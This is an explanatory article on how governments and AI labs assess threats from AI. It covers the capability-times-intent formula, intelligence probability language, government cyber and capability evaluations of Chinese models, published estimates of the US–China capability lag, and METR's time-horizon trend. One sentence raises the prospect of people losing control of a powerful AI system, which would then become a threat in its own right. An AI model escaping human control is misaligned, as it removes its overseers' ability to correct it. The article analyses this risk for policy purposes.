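# How governments and AI labs judge the threat from AI: capability trends and adversary intent

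## What a threat assessment is and who makes one for AI

A threat assessment is a reasoned judgement of how much harm an actor could and would do, written to guide a decision. It combines an estimate of capability (what the actor can do) with an estimate of intent (what the actor means to do, now or later). Governments have long written threat assessments about foreign armies and missile forces, and both governments and AI companies now write them about artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the debate concerns the United States and China, and it usually centres on frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given date.

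The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how widely two readings of the same model can differ. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the language model on 16 July and promised to publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. The next day David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called it "concerning". K3 was the first Chinese system to top a public ranking of front-end coding, and Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race", in a post reported in Axios's *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that K3 had overturned the belief that the best Chinese models trail by six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber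 of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

The US Department of Commerce maintained that America still led, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026). It could cite a test by the British and American government evaluators. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, found that K3 performed well below the leading American models on hacking tasks. The web-page and hacking results can both be right, since they measure different skills.

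By 24 July Sacks had changed his tone. "The Kimi Panic needs to stop", he wrote in a post that appears in TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). Both times he advised light regulation, and even on the first day he had told Axios that America would win if it kept to the president's course. His alarm and his reassurance supported the same advice, which is a reason to ask what decision a threat assessment supports before asking whether it is correct.

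### Capability times intent

The best-known way to combine the two estimates comes from the American political scientist J. David Singer. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the defence analysts' adage "threat = capability × intent" to an article that Singer published in 1958. His version was more careful:

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer's formula describes how threatened a government feels, and the actual danger may be larger or smaller. It multiplies estimated capability by estimated intent, so if either is zero, the perceived threat is zero. Singer proposed reducing capability by having states hand their weapons to the United Nations. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat faded instead because the hostile intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell.

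Suppose an analyst scores each factor from 0 to 10 and multiplies them. Country A is strong and mostly friendly, so it gets 8 for capability and 2 for intent. Country B is weak and hostile, so it gets 2 for capability and 8 for intent. Both products are 16, although the sensible responses differ (keeping good relations with A, and keeping advanced technology away from B). The scores also have no unit, so a 32 does not mean twice the danger of a 16. The formula is useful because the analyst has to write down two estimates that might otherwise merge into one feeling of alarm.

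The estimates also affect each other. Suppose country A doubled its capability from 4 to 8 over the last year, while its intent stayed at 2. The product rises from 8 to 16. But an analyst may take the build-up as a sign of hostility and raise the intent score to 4, which makes the product 32. The analyst has then counted one piece of evidence twice. The inference is sometimes sound, because hostile states do arm, but it needs evidence other than the build-up itself. *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"* (Saperstein, 1994) describes how formal theory also separated the two. One tradition of models, following Lewis Fry Richardson's work on arms races, tracked military capability. A later one tracked the friendliness or hostility between nations and generally left capability out, although common sense suggests that each affects the other.

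Multiplying intent by capability also hides differences in capability when intent is zero. If countries C and D have capabilities of 9 and 1 but both have an intent of 0, both products are 0. If a new government in each country raises intent to 5, the products become 45 and 5, even though neither country has built anything new. Intent can change with an election or a coup, while capability usually takes years to acquire, so an analyst who stops at today's zero ignores the information that matters most for later. Published model weights make this problem worse. The company that releases them may wish nobody harm, but it gives the capability to everyone who downloads the file, and no analyst has scored all of their intentions.

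Security planners often treat threat as one factor in risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat covers actors, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let a threat through, such as a badly defended network, and consequence means the harm that follows. The federation adds that poor oversight of a very powerful AI system is a vulnerability, but if people lose control of the system, it becomes a source of threat itself. Assessors would then have to judge the system's "intent", and the usual evidence about a government's aims would be of little help.

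### Four terms for reading a rival

A worst-case reading means planning as if the rival will do the most harmful thing it can. For Kimi K3, American utilities would prepare for attacks on the power grid using that model or its successor, whether or not anyone in Beijing has considered such an attack. Under a self-interest reading, planners expect the rival to do harm only where that serves its own goals and it can accept the consequences. They would assume that Moonshot wants customers and the Chinese government wants to avoid retaliation, so an attack on the grid becomes likely only if the United States and China are already close to war.

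Either reading can end in misperception, a belief about a rival's capability or intent that differs from the facts. Governments can underestimate or overestimate a threat. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo cites British leaders in the 1930s, who did not grasp how much of Europe Nazi Germany meant to take. Around 1960, Americans who feared a "missile gap" thought the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than it did.

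A security dilemma is a situation in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. The classic treatment is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978). Suppose the US withholds advanced chips so that the Chinese army cannot use them. China then feels less sure of its defences and spends more on military AI, which the US takes as proof that it was right to worry. This can happen even when neither side is mistaken about the facts, which distinguishes the dilemma from misperception. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the danger is especially serious for AI. Some writers believe the first state to build a system far more capable than people could dominate the world, and even the possibility gives each side a reason to hurry.

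### How agencies express doubt

An intelligence agency rarely knows a rival's capability or intent for certain, so its analysts use fixed words for how likely something is. The American standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets these bands:

| Words | Probability |
|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
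| roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| likely, probable | 55–80% |
| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

British agencies use a similar scale with slightly different words, in which "realistic possibility" means roughly 40 to 50%. The scale is intended to stop a minister from hearing 80% when the analyst meant 30%.

A confidence level describes how good the evidence behind a judgement is, which is separate from how likely the event is. High confidence means that the analysts have strong information from several sources, or that the matter allows a firm conclusion. Moderate confidence means credible information with gaps. Low confidence means thin, fragmentary or doubtful evidence. An analyst can have high confidence that an event is unlikely, or call it likely with low confidence because the judgement rests on one informant. The American directive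 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers confuse them.

Technical evaluators instead use statistics to express uncertainty. UK AISI and CAISI gave ranges around their scores for Kimi K3 and warned that the range for its overall cyber ability was wider than for other models, because they had estimated that ability from a single benchmark, a standard set of 41 test tasks. An intelligence analyst would probably lower the confidence level for the same reason but keep the central judgement that K3 trailed.

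A most-likely estimate and a worst case summarize the same beliefs in different ways. An analyst might give a 60% chance that a rival's best model is six to nine months behind, a 30% chance that it is three to six months behind, and a 10% chance that there is no gap. The most-likely estimate is then six to nine months, and the worst case is no gap, which the directive would call "very unlikely". An official who sets trade policy may reasonably work from the most-likely estimate, while one who defends a power grid may have to prepare for the worst case. A worst case reported without its 10% probability would mislead either official.

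### Who judges, and what each can see

No single body has all the evidence about AI threats. The six main kinds of assessor have access to different evidence and hold different powers.

| Judge | What it can see | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Intercepts, human sources, satellite images, open publications | What to tell national leaders |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | How models behave in its own tests | What to test and publish; it has no power to block a release |
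| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | How models behave in its own tests, some of them joint with CAISI | What to test and what to advise ministers; it is not a regulator |
| Defence ministries | Intelligence reports, weapons trials, exercises | Which AI systems to buy and which threats to plan forces against |
| Chinese state and military analysts | China's own labs and chip supply; American models mostly from outside | What to advise party and military leaders |
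| AI labs | Their own unreleased models and the traffic on their services | What to release, with which safeguards, and which accounts to close |

Of these, intelligence agencies come closest to covering both factors in Singer's formula. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American agencies, publishes a yearly summary for the president, the Cabinet, policymakers and the armed forces, most recently the *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). In April 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

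CAISI and AISI measure capability. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce, and has evaluated several Chinese models. It placed one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the American frontier, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. These tests don't measure what Beijing intends, so people who cite the scores add their own judgment of intent. When CAISI published an earlier DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared in a statement on the NIST website that "American AI dominates", but also called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more measured about Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, which it found lagged the American leaders but was also a sign of growing depth in China's AI sector.

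The institutes have more access to some models than to others. For the K3 assessment, they could run American models with the safeguards switched off to measure the most those models could do, but the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited them to a selection of tests. The institutes also don't always publish what they learn. In August 2026, Representative Ro Khanna complained to the Department of Commerce that CAISI had stopped publishing results on how Chinese models manipulate content, which he argued left the government unable to assess the risk properly (Khanna, 2026).

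AI labs can observe their own systems most closely, but they also have the most obvious stake in what others conclude. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, has accused the Chinese firms Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes the alleged evidence as millions of exchanges with American models. A company can look for such exchanges in its own records, but outsiders mostly have to take its word for what it finds. According to TechCentral.ie, critics suspect that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, which are both preparing to go public, want cheap open competitors out of the market. The companies do have that motive, but the accusation could still be true.

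Even people close to the president depend on the labs for news of unreleased models. In September, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace, David Sacks told them in a post to slow down, but conceded, "I don't see what you see in the lab" (Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a framework for companies to share certain advanced models (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*), but the framework is voluntary.

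Chinese assessments are the hardest for outsiders to study. State and military institutes publish journals and policy papers, but what they tell the leadership is secret, so foreigners often rely on official remarks. Yarhi-Milo quotes Chinese officials who, years before the current contest over AI, called American policy a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth". Such a remark may express a sincere belief or be aimed at a foreign audience, and outsiders can't tell which from the words alone.

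Officials who run no tests themselves make the most consequential decisions. Within eight days of K3's release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions on China, and the Department of Commerce was investigating how Moonshot and other firms had obtained American chips. According to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the White House said that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand. A group of 179 start-ups wrote to the administration opposing a ban on foreign models. All of this was under way before 27 July, when Moonshot had promised to publish the model's weights.

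### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

Satellites can photograph missile silos and launchers, and missiles of a given type are much alike. AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", according to Rendall and colleagues, who judge existing measurements of its capabilities to be imprecise and often off target. They warn that two governments can therefore look at the same AI systems, reach opposite conclusions about who is stronger, and each enter a war expecting to win.

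The threat from AI is hard to assess partly because a model is software, so a copy costs almost nothing and can cross a border unseen. Analysts can count the data centres and chips used to train models, but these set only a rough limit on what a developer can make. Private companies also own most of the leading systems, and a government may know less about a model built in its own country than the engineers who trained it do.

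The technology is also dual-use, meaning that the same system can serve civilian and harmful purposes. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of a system that finds weaknesses in software. Defenders can use it to repair the weaknesses, and attackers can use it to exploit them faster. Observers can infer something about an owner's purpose from a warhead but almost nothing from a coding model, so they need other evidence to judge the intent half of Singer's formula.

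The leading models also change while analysts are assessing them. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when CAISI tested it in November 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Pro later overtook it in CAISI's evaluations. GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model by June 2026, but K3 beat it on the institutes' hacking tests in July. An annual assessment would have missed most of these changes.

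## Measuring how far behind a rival's AI is

Capability lag is the time between a leading model's release and the release of a rival's first model with equal measured capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (GitHub user yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag for a model released on date D with score S as D − T, where T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) scored S or higher. The result depends heavily on the test used. In 2026, published estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones ranged from about six weeks to a year.

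### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Officials are most likely to cite the eight-month lag that CAISI reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In April 2026, CAISI ran the model on nine benchmarks in five fields (CAISI, 2026). The table gives the share of tasks solved by V4 Pro and two American models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

| Field | Benchmark | Task | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
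|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real programs | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench | Rewriting tools in another programming language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level questions | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level multiple choice | 90% | 91% | 96% |
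| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Unfamiliar puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition problems | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | School competition problems | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | School competition problems | 96% | 94% | 99% |

CAISI built PortBench itself and kept it private. It also used a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. Private tests matter because public questions can end up in a model's training data, and a model that has memorized the answers will score higher than its ability warrants. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 and 17 points on these two tests, but beat it on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests.

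Memorization probably isn't the whole explanation. V4 Pro also trailed by 14 points on the hacking puzzles, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes as a public benchmark. CAISI ran only some of these puzzles on V4 Pro and estimated the full score. V4 Pro may be weaker at long tasks with many steps. But there is other evidence that public tests make open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared separate sets of public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost half, though it describes its data as imperfect.

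To turn the results into one score, CAISI used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. The version that CAISI chose gives every model i a capability θᵢ and every task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its capability. A computer adjusts all the capability and difficulty estimates together until the predicted successes fit the recorded ones as closely as possible. The method can compare models that took partly different tests, as long as enough tasks overlap. CAISI's chart of the lag drew on 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones. It weighted all fields equally, and all benchmarks equally within each field.

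CAISI reports capability on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1 and a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Opus 4.6 therefore has about three times V4 Pro's odds on any given task, and GPT-5.5 has roughly 14 times its odds. The effect on the chance of success depends on how hard the task is:

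| V4 Pro's chance | Chance for a model 200 points higher | Chance for GPT-5.5, 460 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 61% |
| 50% | 75% | 93% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

The last step is to convert points into months. CAISI plotted the scores against release dates and fitted a straight line through each country's leading models. V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and the American line ran about eight months ahead of the Chinese one. If the American frontier rose from about 800 to 1,260 points in those eight months, it gained more than 50 points a month, so CAISI's margin of error of ±28 points for V4 Pro equals about ±two weeks.

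The choice of tests makes a much larger difference. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind.

CAISI is also an interested party, since it belongs to a department whose secretary promotes American AI. In response to the suspicion that it picked favourable tests, CAISI says it committed to the suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks by their results. That would mean it didn't drop tests on which V4 Pro did well, but the suite could still have favoured American strengths from the start, and outsiders can't rerun PortBench to check.

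The weighting of the tests is also open to dispute. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract-reasoning test among the nine, so it counted for as much as the three mathematics tests together. V4 Pro did poorly on it and very well in mathematics, where every model scored above 90% on nearly everything, so the tests could no longer distinguish between them. The GLM-5.2 results CAISI published in July include no abstract-reasoning test, which makes the two lags hard to compare.

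Item response theory also assumes that one number can describe a model, even one that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking. CAISI's version further assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well, and has promised a fuller account of the method.

Outside companies that host open-weight models sometimes run them badly, which can make the gap look larger than it is. This common objection to tests of such models applies less to CAISI, which ran V4 Pro on cloud chips it controlled and first checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond result.

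### Why the published lags differ

The British institute, AISI, measured a smaller gap, but only for hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave models 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

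GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, shows how much the method matters, because several assessors measured the same model.

| Assessor and measure | American models with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, standard coding benchmarks | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 (April and May 2026) | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
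| AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |

CAISI and AISI used different tests but closely agree on the lag for short hacking tasks. The lag is longer for the simulated attack, where a model has to plan and keep going over many steps. AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

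Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI also calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The two averages cover different periods and different groups of models. OpenAI has released an open-weight model, for example, and some of Alibaba's models are closed. People who quote the four-month figure as "China's lag" are therefore misusing a measure of the gap between open and closed models.

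How far behind Kimi K3 appears to be depends on the index used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) estimated that K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on Epoch's. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and to agent tasks, in which a model works through a job using tools, and K3 is strong in both areas. Epoch's method estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how well it separates models of similar ability. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

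Even with one index, the measured lag depends on how the analyst turns scores into dates. scaling01 estimated that K3 scored between GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March) on Epoch's index. K3 is 5.3 months behind when counting from the weaker model and 4.4 months behind when counting from the stronger one. Fitting lines through all the leading models gives a lag of 6.1 months.

All these estimates measure how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. A planner may care more about how long the follower will need to match the leader's current best. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match it in March 2027, 11 months later. That forecast could be wrong by several months, but 11 months is about twice the lag in the other estimates.

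Gaps reported as percentages are also easy to misread. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the American lead on a leaderboard at 2.7%. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported a gap of 3% on another ranking, LiveBench, down from about 9% in May, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). That 3% measures only the difference between two scores, 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for the best Anthropic model. When the leaders already score above 80, a small difference in points may represent months of work. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) nonetheless presented a gap of about 3% as the smallest on record.

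Assessors disagree even about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence saw it fall to a record low, and AISI saw it narrow in hacking. Epoch AI's average lag for open models rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* described CAISI's results as showing a gap that keeps widening. On hacking, Epoch's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026, closer to the top of AISI's range than the bottom. Each of these trends rests on at most a handful of leading models, so a single strong release can reverse it.

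The joint British and American test of Kimi K3, by UK AISI and CAISI, measured the model's capabilities but did not estimate its lag in months. On exploit development (turning a software flaw into a working attack), K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it on an average of 20 of 41 tasks. In "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

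But K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it access and an instruction, although the simulation had no active defenders. K3 had a limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt, and some users suspect that this cut it short because it writes a lot while reasoning. AISI had already acknowledged, for its earlier tests, that its set-up probably slightly understates what open-weight models can do, since it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

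A lag compares two rivals but doesn't measure how much harm either can do. For a hospital with poor network security, the one attempt in ten that succeeds matters most. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking by Epoch AI's measure, yet Epoch's researchers found that it could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

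### What public tests leave out

Public comparisons date a model from its release, but its developer may have had it for months. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch. If American labs hold their models back longer than Chinese labs do, for safety testing or for fear of regulation, the true lag is longer than the published one. scaling01 thinks the difference in safety testing alone could add a month. Chinese labs may also hold models back, and an analyst who assumes the worst can always suppose that one of them has a better model than it has released. Benchmarks can't settle whether it does, so the question falls to intelligence agencies.

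Benchmarks also measure one copy of a model at a time, while a country's total capability depends on how many copies it can run. That depends largely on compute, meaning the supply of advanced chips. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that chips and memory limit China most, and that its abundant electricity can't make up for a shortage of them. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute are consistent with this. They put GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about eleven times the 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, which was released almost six months later. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

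Lower prices can offset some of a rival's lag in capability. AISI calculated that one full run at its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 runs of V4 Pro for the price of one run of Opus. V4 Pro got less far in each run, but some attacks need only one success in many attempts. CAISI found a smaller price difference between V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

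Nobody has publicly measured how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from distillation, and several leading Chinese labs dispute that their progress depends on it. The exchanges with its models that Anthropic cites against Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax could show that someone collected the outputs, but not how much better the resulting models became.

scaling01 looked for an indirect sign of distillation in the speed of progress. Since some time between August and October 2025, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less compute. Distillation would explain that. So would the fact that it is easier to follow than to lead, or that Chinese labs train for the skills that popular rankings reward. scaling01 also looked mainly at the two fastest-growing Chinese labs, which would make any acceleration look larger, and doesn't consider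 the estimate a good one.

The Decoder suggested that distillation might also explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. American labs put safeguards on the public versions of their models, so a lab that copies their answers might collect plenty of good code but few working attacks. But a lack of specialist training data would produce the same pattern.

The explanation matters because if Chinese labs depend on distillation, American labs can slow them by protecting their models' outputs. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late 2026 that the lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine, as Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation and the United States tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese firms. Because both changes came at about the same time, it will be hard to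 tell which one caused any slowdown, and so how much distillation matters. The article also cites Epoch's six-to-seven-month gap as a gap in overall intelligence, but Epoch measured only hacking.

Military use takes even longer, because an armed force must first buy or adapt a publicly available model, connect it to secret data, test it and train people to use it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the Chinese lag at three to twelve months, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese translation of its report. The center considers the leading Chinese models capable of supporting intelligence analysis and operational planning, but says that energy use and slow responses have so far prevented wide deployment. Part of its evidence is that Chinese models came within five to ten percentage points of American ones on SWE-Bench Pro, but this is a software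 test and therefore weak support for a claim about planning a military operation.

The delay in adoption could easily outweigh the lag between models. Suppose a Chinese model arrives eight months after its American equivalent, and the Chinese army needs 12 months to put it to use while American forces need 24. China would then have the working system four months earlier, despite being behind on every benchmark. If the adoption times were reversed, the American lead would be 20 months. These times are invented, and public evidence on the real ones is thin for both countries. Analysts can't tell from CAISI's chart when a rival's army will have a capability.

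### DeepSeek R1 and the reaction to it

People drew opposite conclusions from much the same facts when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had shown the first prominent such model, o1-preview, four months earlier. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it had not fully caught up. Epoch AI wrote in January that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

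Many investors concluded that AI would need fewer expensive chips than they had thought, and the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value on 27 January. Others took R1 as proof that American export controls on chips had failed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the controls had become more important. In his view, DeepSeek had produced a model close to American ones seven to ten months older, which was roughly what one would expect given the falling cost of AI.

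The claim that China had caught up has held up worst. By Epoch AI's index, American developers made every model at the frontier from 2023 onwards. Later tests suggest that R1 looked so close because it did well on exam questions, even though it was much weaker at programming. CAISI found that R1 answered 87.5% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 90.2% for Anthropic's Opus 4. On real software faults, R1 scored 25% and Opus 4 scored 67%. Opus 4 came out four months after R1, so these results don't measure the gap in January.

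The evidence on whether R1 spread as predicted is mixed. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, unlike GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding jobs that businesses pay Anthropic for. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, though downloads are a poor measure of useful work. People who saw R1 as the start of a trend were closer to the truth than those who dismissed it, because Moonshot and Z.ai have since produced stronger models.

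DeepSeek's later gains have renewed some analysts' doubts about export controls, but reported delays at Z.ai suggest that a shortage of chips does slow Chinese labs. It is hard to know how good Chinese models would be by now if their makers could have bought any chip they wanted.

Qian also argues that many people in Washington still feel the "DeepSeek shock" that followed R1 and suspect a hidden Chinese advantage, although tests over the past year have consistently found Chinese models behind. Several people there told Qian that the United States should extend its lead so that it could slow down, but none had a clear answer when Qian asked how large a lead would be enough.

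## From capability trends to forecasts of danger

The lead a country needs over its rivals depends on how fast AI improves, so officials who compare rivals also need to forecast its progress. In most forecasts, an analyst chooses a measure of ability, fits a curve to the scores of past models and extends it to a future date, then argues that a model with the predicted score could do a particular kind of harm. Any of these steps can go wrong, and an early mistake carries through to the final warning.

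The best-known trend line comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and business people share the graph constantly, often to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported in February 2026 that METR's latest results had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked".

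### How METR measures a time horizon

For most of 2026 METR used a suite of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, then averages the times of successful attempts. Experts estimate the time for tasks that have no usable measurements. Each model attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

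METR assumes that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) can be rewritten as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. A computer finds the values of h and β that best fit each model's results. The chance is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success declines with length. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. If β were 0.6, it would have an 82% chance at a one-hour task and a 20% chance at a 120-hour task. Its 80% horizon would be only about 70 minutes.

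The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though people often mistake it for how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals METR times don't know the code in advance, so they are comparable to someone new to a project, such as a freelancer. An experienced employee would often be faster.

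### Choosing a start date

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. With a doubling time of d days, a 12-hour horizon grows to 12 × 2^(365/d) hours in one year. The last column of the table shows when a model would reach 167 hours, about a month of human work, counting from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

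| Trend measured since | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | One month of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 44 hours | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 83 hours | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 206 hours | January 2027 |

An official who projects the trend since 2019 forward one year would plan for models that can do about a week of human work. Projecting the trend since 2024 gives about five weeks. The longer trend is based on more data, but the shorter one may better reflect how labs now train models. The choice between them should depend on what is driving the growth. *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

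A shorter doubling time also widens the capability gap produced by a given lag between rivals. A country eight months behind has models with a horizon about 2.4 times shorter than the leader's if the doubling time is 196 days, and 6.6 times shorter if it is 89 days.

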